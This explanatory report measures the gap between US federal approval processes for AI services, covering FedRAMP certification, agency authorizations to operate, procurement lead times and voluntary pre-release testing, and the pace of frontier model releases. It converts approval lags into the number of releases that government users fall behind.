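# Government authorization timelines and the pace of frontier AI releases: measuring the gap

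## What is timed and how the gap is calculated

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when it is released. Developers release new ones every few weeks or months, while governments work to a different schedule. Before US federal agency staff can use a new AI service, an official must accept the security risk of running it, and the agency must buy access. Since June 2026, an executive order has also invited developers to let the government test some models before release.

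The three waits are security authorization of a service, purchase by an agency, and review of a model before public release. Different officials make each decision and the records differ, although people tend to call all three "government approval". Security authorization and purchase delay only government users, while a review before release can delay everyone. All three are US federal procedures, so their durations may not apply elsewhere.

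### One service, three waits

Larkfield, an imaginary company, has trained a model called Lark 4. It plans to sell the model to the public and federal agencies as a cloud service, meaning software that runs on the vendor's machines and is used over the internet. Day 0 is the first day the public can use Lark 4.

Pre-release review, in which the government tests a model before its developer offers it to the general public, happens before day 0. It is based on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency consults other officials and then decides whether a model passes a classified threshold of hacking ability. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other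 trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. Larkfield can decline, since the scheme is voluntary and the order creates no power to require a licence.

Suppose Larkfield takes part, hands Lark 4 over to the government on day −55 and gives the trusted partners access on day −25. The 30-day period ends when the partners get access. The order sets no interval between partner access and public release, so the remaining 25 days are Larkfield's choice. The 30 days of government access may also delay the release by much less than 30 days, because Larkfield can use the same weeks for testing it would have done anyway.

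Very little of this process has a public date. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had finalized the arrangements on August 3 without disclosing the document, the test metrics or the date on which companies would start. In September the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On October 13, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unsettled question. Outsiders can see day 0, but they learn the handover date only if the company or an official discloses it.

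With Lark 4 on the market, Larkfield turns to security. An authorization to operate, or ATO, is the decision that lets an agency switch a service on. NIST's *authorization to operate*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, uses the definition in a 2016 White House circular. It defines an ATO as the official decision by a senior federal official to authorize the operation of an information system and explicitly accept the risk to the agency, individuals, other organizations and the country, given an agreed set of security and privacy controls. According to NIST's *authorizing official* entry, the person who signs takes formal responsibility for running the system at an acceptable level of risk. Each ATO therefore has a named official, an agency and a date.

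FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, assesses the security of a cloud service once so that many agencies can reuse the result instead of repeating the tests. FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* says that law and White House policy require agencies to follow the programme's rules. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people inside and outside government had taken a "FedRAMP authorization" for a blanket acceptance of risk, and the programme now uses the term FedRAMP Certification instead. Under FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), agencies must still complete the ATO process for their own systems that use a certified service.

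The agency does not have to redo the testing. In a May draft of those rules, FedRAMP (2026) required agencies to base their decision on the existing certification package and barred them from adding their own security requirements unless the agency head or a delegate found a demonstrable need. It also required them to send each ATO letter to FedRAMP, which would give the programme a dated record of every decision.

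FedRAMP certification has four classes, A to D. Class A is an entry level with minimal assurance, and classes B, C and D roughly match the older low, moderate and high levels. The older of the two certification routes, Rev5, relies mainly on documented plans. The newer route, FedRAMP 20x, was announced in March 2025. It relies on automated evidence and needs no sponsoring agency for most services. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027.

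Larkfield applies directly to FedRAMP for Class B. It spends the first 120 days closing security gaps, documenting its controls and collecting evidence. From day 120 to day 180, a third-party assessor, a private firm paid by the vendor, tests the service against FedRAMP's requirements. FedRAMP (2026) no longer uses the abbreviation "3PAO" for these firms and counts itself as the final assessor. Larkfield applies on day 200, a reviewer opens the file on day 240, and the certification arrives on day 270.

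Some of these dates are public, and others are internal to the company. FedRAMP requires vendors to be listed on its Marketplace before they apply. Under FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), vendors starting initial implementation have been able to get a listing since July 6, 2026. The public listing date can now be months earlier than the application, so a duration counted from such a listing is not comparable with older figures that start at the application.

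Meanwhile, an agency has decided it wants Lark. On day 210, its contracting officer accepts a complete request from the office that will use the service. The officer publishes a solicitation (an invitation to vendors to make offers) on day 250 and awards the contract on day 310. The time from solicitation to award is the procurement administrative lead time, or PALT. *Reducing procurement administrative lead time using modern business practices* (Wooten, 2021) made that the definition for the whole federal government. Both dates go into the Federal Procurement Data System, a central database, for contracts and orders above a certain threshold. That threshold was generally $250,000 when the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, examined the data in *Defense Contracts* (2024).

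The agency's authorizing official signs the ATO on day 345. Accounts and training take another 20 days, and the staff log in on day 365.

Cases do not always follow this order. When a vendor on Rev5 finds an agency sponsor, the ATO comes first, because the certification rules of FedRAMP (2026) require the sponsor's signed letter before the vendor applies. "Time to authorization" may therefore end at an agency's signature in one data set and at FedRAMP's in another.

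### Where a duration starts and ends

Larkfield's year yields quite different numbers, all of them correct.

| Counted from | Counted to | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Government gets the model | Trusted partners get it | 30 |
| Government gets the model | Public release | 55 |
| FedRAMP reviewer opens the file | Certification | 30 |
| Application to FedRAMP | Certification | 70 |
| Start of preparation | Certification | 270 |
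| Solicitation | Contract award (PALT) | 60 |
| Contracting officer accepts the request | Contract award | 100 |
| Public release | Agency staff log in | 365 |

A FedRAMP official could say that authorizing Lark took 30 days, counting only the review, while Larkfield's sales director could say that it took nine months. Those nine months, or 270 days, include 120 days of preparation, 60 of outside assessment, 20 of assembling the application, 40 in the queue and 30 of review. The government had the application for only the last 70 days. The vendor may well have spent the other 200 on work that the government's rules made necessary, so it would be wrong to call them the vendor's own delay, but a faster government review would not have shortened them.

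Agency-sponsored cases have even more stages. FedRAMP's *Agency Authorization Playbook* has separate headings for the readiness assessment, pre-authorization, the full security assessment, the agency's review of the package, remediation, the agency's final review and ATO, and a further review by FedRAMP. During remediation the vendor fixes what the assessor found, so officials spend some days waiting for the vendor even late in the process.

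A reform can halve a programme's review time by requiring more from vendors before they apply. Preparation then takes longer, and users may wait as long as before. Only a duration that spans all the stages would show this shift, but the date when preparation began is usually unpublished.

A delay between assessment and application can also create work for the vendor, which may have to pay for a second assessment. For Class B on the Rev5 route, FedRAMP wants an independent assessment completed within the previous three months and a package that the vendor has verified within the previous seven days. An assessor can refresh an older assessment by reviewing what has changed since, but if it is more than nine months old, the vendor needs a new one.

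Procurement figures also depend on where the count starts. Wooten's memorandum starts it at the final solicitation, which excludes market research, the writing of requirements, and any draft solicitations an agency circulates for comment. The Defense Department has a separate tool for its largest purchases that records 12 milestones, four of them before the solicitation. The central database holds only two milestones. Some offices use the name PALT for a longer period. Lomelin, in *Procurement Administrative Lead Time (PALT)*, starts the count for Indian Affairs, part of the Interior Department, when the contracting officer accepts a complete requirements package. MCIWEST's *Procurement Administrative Lead Time*, a planning guide from a Marine Corps office, uses much the same starting point. Lark's PALT is 100 days if counted from the accepted package and 60 days if counted from the final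 solicitation, as in the government-wide definition.

The reported lead time can even be zero, because Wooten sets the solicitation date equal to the award date when an agency orders at prices already fixed in an existing contract and has nothing left to negotiate. An agency that bought Lark this way would report no lead time, even if its staff had spent months debating whether to order.

AI purchases fit the definition less well than most purchases do. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), vendors sometimes brought AI capabilities to agencies that had no specific requirement for them, and some agencies used agreements outside the federal acquisition regulations. When a vendor initiates the sale, it may be unclear when the need arose. An agreement outside the regulations may have no PALT, since the definition covers contracts and orders.

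### Cases that have not finished

Most published averages cover finished cases only, because an unfinished case has no end date. That makes a process look faster than it is.

Suppose ten companies apply on the same day. Six are approved, after 100, 150, 200, 250, 300 and 350 days. On day 400, three are still waiting and one has given up. The six approvals took 225 days on average, but that is a poor forecast for an eleventh applicant because it leaves out the other four companies.

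GAO points out that agencies report to the central procurement database only after they award a contract, so stalled or abandoned purchases do not appear in it.

The distortion is worst for new programmes. FedRAMP opened the 20x pipelines for Classes B and C on August 31, 2026. By December 5, no application made through them could have taken more than 96 days, so the average for finished applications would have been below that however long the process really takes. Grouping cases by start date and stating how many remain open would correct this, but few of the published figures allow it.

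Unlike a mean, a median (the middle value) can be calculated before every case has closed. For the ten companies, it is 325 days, midway between the fifth and sixth shortest times. The three companies still waiting won't change it, because their times will all be longer than 350 days. But calculating a median requires a list of everyone who started, and it can't be done while half or more of the cases are unfinished.

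GAO prefers medians in its work on defense contracts because extreme values affect them less. If nine services wait 100 days each and a tenth waits 1,100 days, the median is 100 days and the mean is 200. A vendor planning its year should use the median, along with some idea of how long the slowest cases take. The manager of the review office needs the mean to estimate how many files will be open at once. If one new application arrives every ten days and the mean wait is 200 days, about 20 files are open at any time, but a manager who plans with the median will expect ten.

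The median preparation time plus the median review time does not generally equal the median total time, so a total based on separately published stage medians is only a rough guide.

### From days to releases behind

A one-year lag matters more for a product that its maker replaces every six weeks than for office furniture. Let T be the release interval, the number of days between one release and the next. Let L be the lag, here the number of days from a version's public release to its availability to government users. Assume for now that releases come at regular intervals and that each version goes through its own approval, reaches government users after L days, and does not have to wait for any other version.

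At any moment, the versions that the public has and government users lack are those released in the last L days. One comes out every T days, so on average:

releases behind = L / T

Network engineers use the same measure for sensors and data feeds. *The Age of Gossip in Networks* (Yates, 2021) calls it version age, the number of versions by which a receiver's latest update is out of date. *Version Age of Information in Clustered Gossip Networks* (2021) distinguishes version age, which rises by one only when a new version appears, from ordinary age, which grows daily even if nothing newer exists.

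The age in days is easy to find too. A version is L days old when it reaches government users and L + T days old just before its successor replaces it. It ages steadily in between, so the average is the midpoint:

average age of the newest approved version = L + T/2

If T is 45 days and Lark's lag is 365 days, government users are on average 365/45, or 8.1, releases behind. They are eight releases behind for 40 days out of every 45 and nine behind for the other five. Their newest version is between 365 and 410 days old, with an average age of 387.5 days.

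With a lag of 30 days, government users are on average 0.67 releases behind. For 30 days out of every 45 they lack the latest version, and for the other 15 they have the same version as the public. The average age of their version falls to 52.5 days. The lag does not cause 22.5 of those days, since a member of the public who gets each version on release day also uses one that is 22.5 days old on average. The difference in average age between the government's version and the public's always equals the lag, L.

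Real releases are irregular, which changes the average age but not the average number of releases behind. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) gives a general formula. With a constant lag L, the average age is L plus the mean of the squared intervals divided by twice the mean interval. If releases alternate between gaps of 15 and 75 days, the mean interval is still 45 days, but the second term is 2,925/90, or 32.5 days, instead of 22.5. The average age rises because any given day is more likely to fall in a long gap, when versions get older.

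The assumption that approvals run in parallel affects the gap more than it seems to. If an office handled one version at a time, took 365 days for each, and always picked up the newest one when it was free, users would be about 12 releases behind, with a version about 570 days old. Something similar happens wherever there are too few reviewers for the number of versions.

Assuming that each version needs its own approval can overstate the gap. FedRAMP certifies a "cloud service offering", and if a vendor may add new models to an already approved service, the 365 days delay only the first model. For later models, L is the time the vendor takes to add each one. If that takes 30 days, users would be 0.67 releases behind.

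The choice of T can change the result as much as the choice of L. An agency tied to one vendor should use that vendor's release interval. An agency that wants the best model from any vendor should use the interval for the whole field, which is shorter. If some developer released a frontier model every 15 days, the same 365-day lag would put users 24 releases behind instead of eight. The formula also treats every release as equal. Yates and colleagues allow for this kind of problem with a penalty that need not rise linearly with age, but using one here would require measuring how much each new model adds for government work. Without that measurement, the usefulness of the count depends on the rule for what counts as a release.

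## Release records: how often frontier models appear

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the developers of the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, each sell several sizes of model at once and revise them between generations. Any figure for how often they release a frontier model therefore depends on which sizes and revisions it includes.

The table below counts a model if it had a new name or version number and belonged to the strongest tier its developer then offered for general work. This rule excludes small, cheap models (OpenAI's mini, Anthropic's Haiku, Google's Flash) and versions of an existing model that use more computing per answer, such as GPT-5 Pro. Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet appears only twice, as versions 3.7 and 4.5, because each outscored every earlier Claude model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI builds that index by combining scores from many tests into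 one number. Models that a developer launched on the same day count as one release. The release date is the first day outside customers could use the model, even as a preview.

| Date | Developer | Model | Days since developer's last | Days since any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 5, 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro | – | – |
| Feb 24, 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 19 |
| Feb 27, 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | – | 3 |
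| Mar 25, 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 26 |
| Apr 16, 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 48 | 22 |
| May 22, 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 87 | 36 |
| Aug 5, 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 75 | 75 |
| Aug 7, 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 113 | 2 |
| Sep 29, 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55 | 53 |
| Nov 13, 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 98 | 45 |
| Nov 18, 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 238 | 5 |
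| Nov 24, 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 56 | 6 |
| Dec 11, 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 28 | 17 |
| Feb 5, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 | 56 |
| Feb 5, 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 56 | 0 |
| Feb 19, 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 | 14 |
| Mar 5, 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 28 | 14 |
| Apr 16, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 42 |
| Apr 23, 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 49 | 7 |
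| May 28, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 | 35 |
| Jun 9, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 12 |
| Jul 9, 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | 77 | 30 |
| Jul 24, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 45 | 15 |
| Sep 1, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 39 | 39 |
| Sep 3, 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 2 |
| Sep 22, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 19 |
| Oct 13, 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 236 | 21 |
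| Nov 9, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 48 | 27 |
| Nov 10, 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 | 1 |

Gemini dates up to 3.1 Pro come from Google's log for software developers, and those for Gemini 4 come from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Anthropic's *Release notes* date the Claude models from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5, and Epoch AI's data date the earlier ones. Epoch AI's data also date OpenAI's models up to July 2026, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) dates GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's notes have no entry for Fable 5.2, so its date here is November 9, the day Google Cloud began offering it. That date is probably right, because Google Cloud listed each of the four previous Claude models on the day Anthropic launched it.

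Some other dates depend on what a buyer would accept as a release. Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, revised it twice, and released the stable version 84 days after the experimental one. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organizations, and other paying customers were due to get access within days. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after launch and restored it on July 1, 2026.

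Developers can also withdraw a release quickly. Google shut down the Gemini 3 Pro preview on March 9, 2026, 111 days after launching it, and redirected users to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A four-month approval process starting at launch and covering only that preview would have ended after the shutdown.

### Median intervals

Sorting the intervals in the table gives the medians.

| Developer | Intervals in days, shortest to longest | Median | Mean |
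|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28, 28, 48, 49, 56, 56, 77, 98, 113 | 56 | 61 |
| Anthropic | 12, 21, 39, 42, 45, 48, 55, 56, 70, 73, 75, 87 | 51.5 | 52 |
| Google | 28, 48, 93, 236, 238 | 93 | 129 |
| All three | 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 12, 14, 14, 15, 17, 19, 19, 21, 22, 26, 27, 30, 35, 36, 39, 42, 45, 53, 56, 75 | 19 | 23 |

OpenAI and Anthropic each put out a main release roughly every seven or eight weeks. The median intervals describe a typical wait between releases, but dividing a lag by the mean interval gives a better estimate of how many releases it spans, because the mean reflects how many releases fit into a long period.

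The table omits two later OpenAI models because their launch dates are uncertain. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists GPT-6.1 Sol, which has near-Astra performance, and GPT-6.2 Astra was also on the market by December 2026. Including them would have little effect on OpenAI's own median, which would be between 49 and 56 days for any launch dates between September 3 and December 5, but could lower the median for all three developers from 19 days to as little as 14.5.

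Google's median is much less reliable. It rests on five intervals, and two of them last nearly eight months. Google released four numbered Flash models between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4, but the rule excludes them as a cheaper tier. On Epoch AI's index, however, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash scored about the same as 3.1 Pro, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 2.5 points higher, making it Google's best model that summer. Adding the four Flash releases cuts Google's median from 93 days to 48. The median for all three barely changes, from 19 days to 18.

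### How the counting rule changes the answer

A much broader rule counts every variant. The first row below covers all of the three developers' models that Epoch AI scored between February 2025 and August 2026, plus the later launches dated above or in the developers' logs. The last row counts only models, from any developer, that set a new best score on Epoch AI's index.

| What counts | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | All three |
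|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every variant | 37 | 33 | 23 | 9 |
| Main releases | 56 | 51.5 | 93 | 19 |
| New best score | – | – | – | 48 |

*Median interval in days.*

Google is the slowest of the three on main releases and the fastest on variants. The pooled interval ranges from 9 to 48 days, so "every week or so" and "every seven weeks" can both accurately describe how often frontier models appear.

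The median of 48 days comes from the ten intervals between eleven record-setting models, from Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: 16, 23, 28, 42, 47, 49, 55, 56, 58 and 61 days. No model in Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026 had beaten Fable 5, so an eleventh interval was still unfinished at 84 days. Including it as the longest interval raises the median to 49 days.

GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points and o3-pro beat o3 by 0.5, far less than the margin of error on any of those scores. Without these two records, the median interval between records is still 48 days, but the mean rises from 44 to 54.

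How often a new record appears depends on the benchmark used. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) reports that the average gap between benchmark leaders, over the latest five records, fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. On Epoch AI's index, the last five intervals before the end of 2025 average 48 days. An agency would do well to pick a benchmark that resembles its own work.

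The title of Keenable's article refers to a count of all 223 releases from ten developers, including 63 from OpenAI and 27 from Anthropic. A count like this gives the most weight to whichever company sells the most versions.

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) shows the steepest rise in release frequency. It covers 67 flagship text and reasoning models that seven developers released between March 2023 and July 2026, counting same-day launches once. The average gap between releases was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in early 2026. Segreto warns that much of the fall is a composition effect, because more companies began releasing models.

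The arithmetic behind that effect is simple. A developer that releases every T days contributes 1/T releases a day, and the rates add up:

pooled mean interval = 1 / (1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + 1/T₃ + …)

For the mean intervals of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, this calculation gives 23 days between releases, as in the table. Seven developers each releasing a model every 56 days, no faster than OpenAI does now, would together release one every 8 days. Segreto notes that adding Alibaba, Mistral and two more Chinese developers would shorten the interval further.

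For an agency tied to one supplier, the relevant count is that supplier's main releases, or sometimes only those in a single product line. Anthropic's 51.5-day figure combines two lines, Opus and the more powerful Fable. An agency that buys only Opus saw new versions at intervals of 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days, a median of 70.

Most of the 29 releases in the table were not the best in the world on the day they came out, so an agency that can switch suppliers and wants the best model available could have skipped them. The record-setting rule is the better guide for such an agency, and its 48-day interval is close to the interval for a single leading supplier.

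Counting every variant suits a reviewer who has to look at each one separately, such as a security team whose rules treat a small model as a new system. For users, that count mostly overstates how much they are missing.

### More releases or faster progress

Developers could release models twice as often by splitting each improvement across two releases. Version numbers are not enough to tell whether they are doing this. For example, GPT-5.1 scored 149.6 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below GPT-5's 150.0, and Anthropic presented Opus 5 as close to Fable 5 at half the price.

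More frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a developer's internal models improve by a steady one point a month. With one release a year, the best public model is on average six points behind the internal one. If the developer switches to monthly releases, the average shortfall drops to half a point. A chart of the best public score will show 5.5 extra points of growth during the switch, although research has not sped up.

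Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with this by preparing the same data in four ways. The first keeps only models that set a new best score on release, and the second keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The third records the best score available each day, which produces a staircase. The fourth replaces the staircase with straight lines between successive records. In the example above, those lines would rise one point a month both before and after the switch, so the illusion disappears.

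Epoch AI then tested eight curves, from a single straight line to explosive growth, on each of four measures of capability: its own index, an index of mathematics tests, the length of task a model can complete (as measured by the evaluation group METR), and WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, measured how well the curve predicted the later data, and repeated this as the training window grew.

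Three of the four measures accelerated, and the conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one two to three times steeper for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and its data from before reasoning models cover only about a year, so a change would be hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. Progress may have sped up less in government work such as drafting or casework.

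In a later update, with data to September 1, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best score has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. It describes an 8-point gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The list of record-setting models in that update can be used to roughly separate how often records came from how much each one added. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, non-reasoning models set a record every 80 days and added 1.3 points each time, on average. From o1-mini in September 2024 to Fable 5, reasoning models set a record every 53 days and added 2.2 points. On these figures, records became 1.5 times as frequent and the gains 1.7 times as large.

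The increase in frequency is doubtful, though, because it depends on the 352 days after GPT-4, when the best score rose by only 0.3 points. If the count starts at the end of that lull, with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, non-reasoning records came every 46 days, slightly more often than reasoning records do. Growth in that period was about 11 points a year, so the later rise to 14 is smaller than it first appears. Even with this later start, each new record now adds more points than it used to.

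The best score has risen at a steady rate since September 2024. Segreto's pooled interval between releases fell sharply over the same period, so the extra releases have not made the score rise faster. Users who are a year behind are therefore missing about 14 points of capability, whether developers delivered those points in four releases or twelve. The line fitted to these scores ends with Fable 5 in June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4.

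### Is everyone speeding up?

In June 2026 the management scholar Ethan Mollick suggested that only Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing models at an increasing pace. He would expect this pattern if AI were already helping, even in a limited way, to build its successors.

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counted major releases from five developers. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was releasing models at a rate of 6 a year, roughly triple its earlier rate, and OpenAI at 5, more than double its earlier rate. DeepSeek held steady at 2. Google's rate was flat through 2025, then rose quickly to 4. SwiftAlerts concluded that two developers were accelerating and three were not, but cautioned that money, management or a decision to ship more often could explain the pattern as well as AI self-improvement could.

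Segreto's averages also show the two leaders releasing models more often. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in early 2026, while OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. OpenAI's last drop was only about a third, although Segreto describes the pattern as a clean halving each year.

The release table supports the claim best for Anthropic. Its first six intervals between releases lasted 55 to 87 days, and its last six lasted 12 to 48. Part of the change came from Fable, which Anthropic added as a second top line in June 2026. Opus releases alone also sped up, but less, from an average of 82 days over the previous four intervals to 53 over the last three.

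OpenAI's trend is less clear. Its median interval between releases fell from 73 days for intervals ending in 2025 to 56 days for those ending in 2026, but within 2026 the intervals went from 28 days in early spring to 49, then 77, then 56. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, which suggests that its pace has picked up again.

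The two counts disagree about Google: Segreto shows the gap between its releases widening in 2026, while SwiftAlerts shows Google speeding up. The Flash models probably explain the difference. Google released only Flash models between February and October 2026, and when they are counted, the intervals between its releases shrank from 89 days to 63, 23 and 20. Both counts also stop before Gemini 4, which Google released as four models in the 36 days from October 13. Whatever was true in June, it is hard to argue in December that Google is not speeding up.

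Meta's record shows how much a count of frontier releases depends on the cut-off for "frontier". Both counts list no frontier model from Meta since April 2025, but Epoch AI's data include its Muse Spark, from April 2026, which scored six points below the best model at the time.

Pooling the three developers in the table hides most of these differences. The pooled median interval fell modestly, from 20.5 days for releases in 2025 to 17 for those in 2026. Segreto's pooled figure fell much more, from 14 days to 8, and a good deal of that drop must come from the other four developers and from models below the top tier.

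### What could lengthen the intervals

Segreto doubts that the past trend can continue. Developers used to save improvements for an annual flagship, and they can switch to smaller, more frequent releases only once. Halving the time between releases again would need a new cause, such as faster training or automated research. But competition discourages developers from slowing down, since customers can move to a rival within months.

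According to Axios, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add testing after determining that the model's hacking ability could reach the "critical" threshold in the company's safety rules. Governments can also delay releases.

Anthropic has gone furthest in slowing its development and release of frontier models. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier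 model in its own capabilities research.

Starting pretraining six weeks late need not delay the next launch, because developers can build several releases on one pretrained model. If the full six weeks did delay a single Anthropic release, a typical interval of 51.5 days would become 93.5. The pause blocks the general release of every new frontier model, including upgrades to existing ones, until the filters are good enough, which could take weeks or much longer.

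Anthropic made 13 of the 29 releases in the table. If it stopped releasing models while OpenAI and Google kept their average pace, the pooled mean interval between releases would rise from 23 days to about 42. Agencies that use Claude would be fewer releases behind, even if their approvals took as long as before.

None of this was visible in the release record by December 5, 2026, when Fable 5.2 was 26 days old. Anthropic's longest gap between releases since February 2025 is 87 days, and the current gap will exceed that only if the company releases nothing before February 5, 2027.

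## Programme records: how long security authorization took before 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic now release a main model every seven or eight weeks. Before 2025, a cloud service seeking FedRAMP authorization spent about that long with its outside assessor alone, and the later steps took longer.

FedRAMP then had only its older, document-based process. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes two paths through it. On the first, the Joint Authorization Board (JAB) chose which services to review. Its members were the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP. On the second, which all other vendors had to use, an agency sponsored the vendor. By September 2024, sponsorship was the only path open.

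### From sponsor to final review

A sponsor is the first agency to authorize a service. Four of the providers that GAO questioned had trouble finding one, because agencies wanted to use their services but did not want the cost of sponsorship. The Department of Veterans Affairs put its cost at about $380,000 for each of the 27 services it sponsored between 2020 and 2022. Treasury's estimates ran as high as $706,000. Schellman's *Timeline for FedRAMP Process*, a guide from an assessment firm, does not estimate how long it takes to find a sponsor because experiences vary too much.

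To attract a sponsor, a vendor could pay for an optional readiness assessment. If FedRAMP accepted the result, it labelled the service "FedRAMP Ready". Once an agency had agreed to be the sponsor, FedRAMP held a kick-off meeting with the agency and the vendor.

The vendor then completed its system security plan, which describes the security requirements and the controls that meet them. FedRAMP required vendors to use its own templates, and one provider told GAO that it had to write entirely new documentation as a result. Eight providers said that changing their services to meet the requirements was costly and slow. Several of them had built their services for commercial customers and had to re-engineer the infrastructure.

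Next, the third-party assessor drew up a test plan with the agency's input, tested the service and reported the results. FedRAMP told vendors in its *Agency Authorization Path* to freeze development of the service during testing. Schellman, an assessor, estimates that the whole assessment takes 7 to 10 weeks. Lazarus Alliance's *2026 FedRAMP Assessment* gives a median of 42 business days, or about 59 calendar days, from kickoff to draft report. That median comes from only 12 assessments completed by Lazarus Alliance, also an assessor, and some of them may date from after 2024.

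Waiting for an assessor could add more time. In GSA's record of a 2024 advisory committee meeting, an official from the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation said assessors were often too busy to take on new projects.

After the assessment, the vendor wrote a plan for fixing the weaknesses found. The agency reviewed the whole package, sent back questions, made a final risk analysis and signed the ATO. According to FedRAMP's *Is there an additional level of effort*, the first agency's review may take longer if parts of the package are unclear, incomplete or inconsistent. The only duration for this stage comes from a vendor, Box, whose *How To Get FedRAMP Agency ATO Authorization* puts the agency authorization process at four to five months. That figure may or may not include the outside assessment.

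Agencies and vendors blamed each other for delays. Officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that vendors were slow to answer questions, and four agencies said that vendors often arrived unprepared. One vendor complained that agencies had no formal review process, and another said that authorizing officials changed so often that it had to keep briefing new ones.

In the last step, FedRAMP staff reviewed the assessment plan and report, the vendor dealt with any remaining problems, and FedRAMP listed the service as authorized. At the start of fiscal 2025, in October 2024, final authorization was taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two, according to FedRAMP's own account of the fiscal year (FedRAMP, 2025).

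| Step | Duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a sponsor | Too variable to estimate | Schellman |
| Security plan and changes to the service | No direct figure | – |
| Outside assessment | 7–10 weeks | Schellman's estimate |
| Outside assessment, kickoff to draft report | Median of 59 days | Lazarus Alliance, 12 cases |
| Agency authorization | 4–5 months, perhaps including the assessment | Box's estimate |
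| FedRAMP's final review | Over 1 year, at times nearly 2 | FedRAMP, late 2024 |
| Whole process, once the vendor has a sponsor | 2–3 years | FedRAMP, late 2024 |

If Box's figure includes the assessment, the timed steps total 16 to 29 months. Subtracting that from FedRAMP's two to three years leaves seven or eight months for preparation. This result is rough because the estimates come from different organizations and years.

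The sponsoring agency had already signed its ATO, so its staff could use the service during FedRAMP's long final review. The agencies most exposed to the delay were those that wanted to rely on FedRAMP's decision instead of doing a first review themselves.

### The backlog of fiscal 2024

FedRAMP completed 49 authorizations in fiscal 2024, which ended on September 30, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). That was well below demand, since vendors had submitted 67 packages in fiscal 2023, a record at the time, according to a July progress report by FedRAMP (2025).

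At the start of fiscal 2025, nearly 90 services were waiting and FedRAMP planned to complete only 50 that year. At that rate, a service joining the back of the queue would wait about 22 months. This fits FedRAMP's admission that some final reviews were approaching two years.

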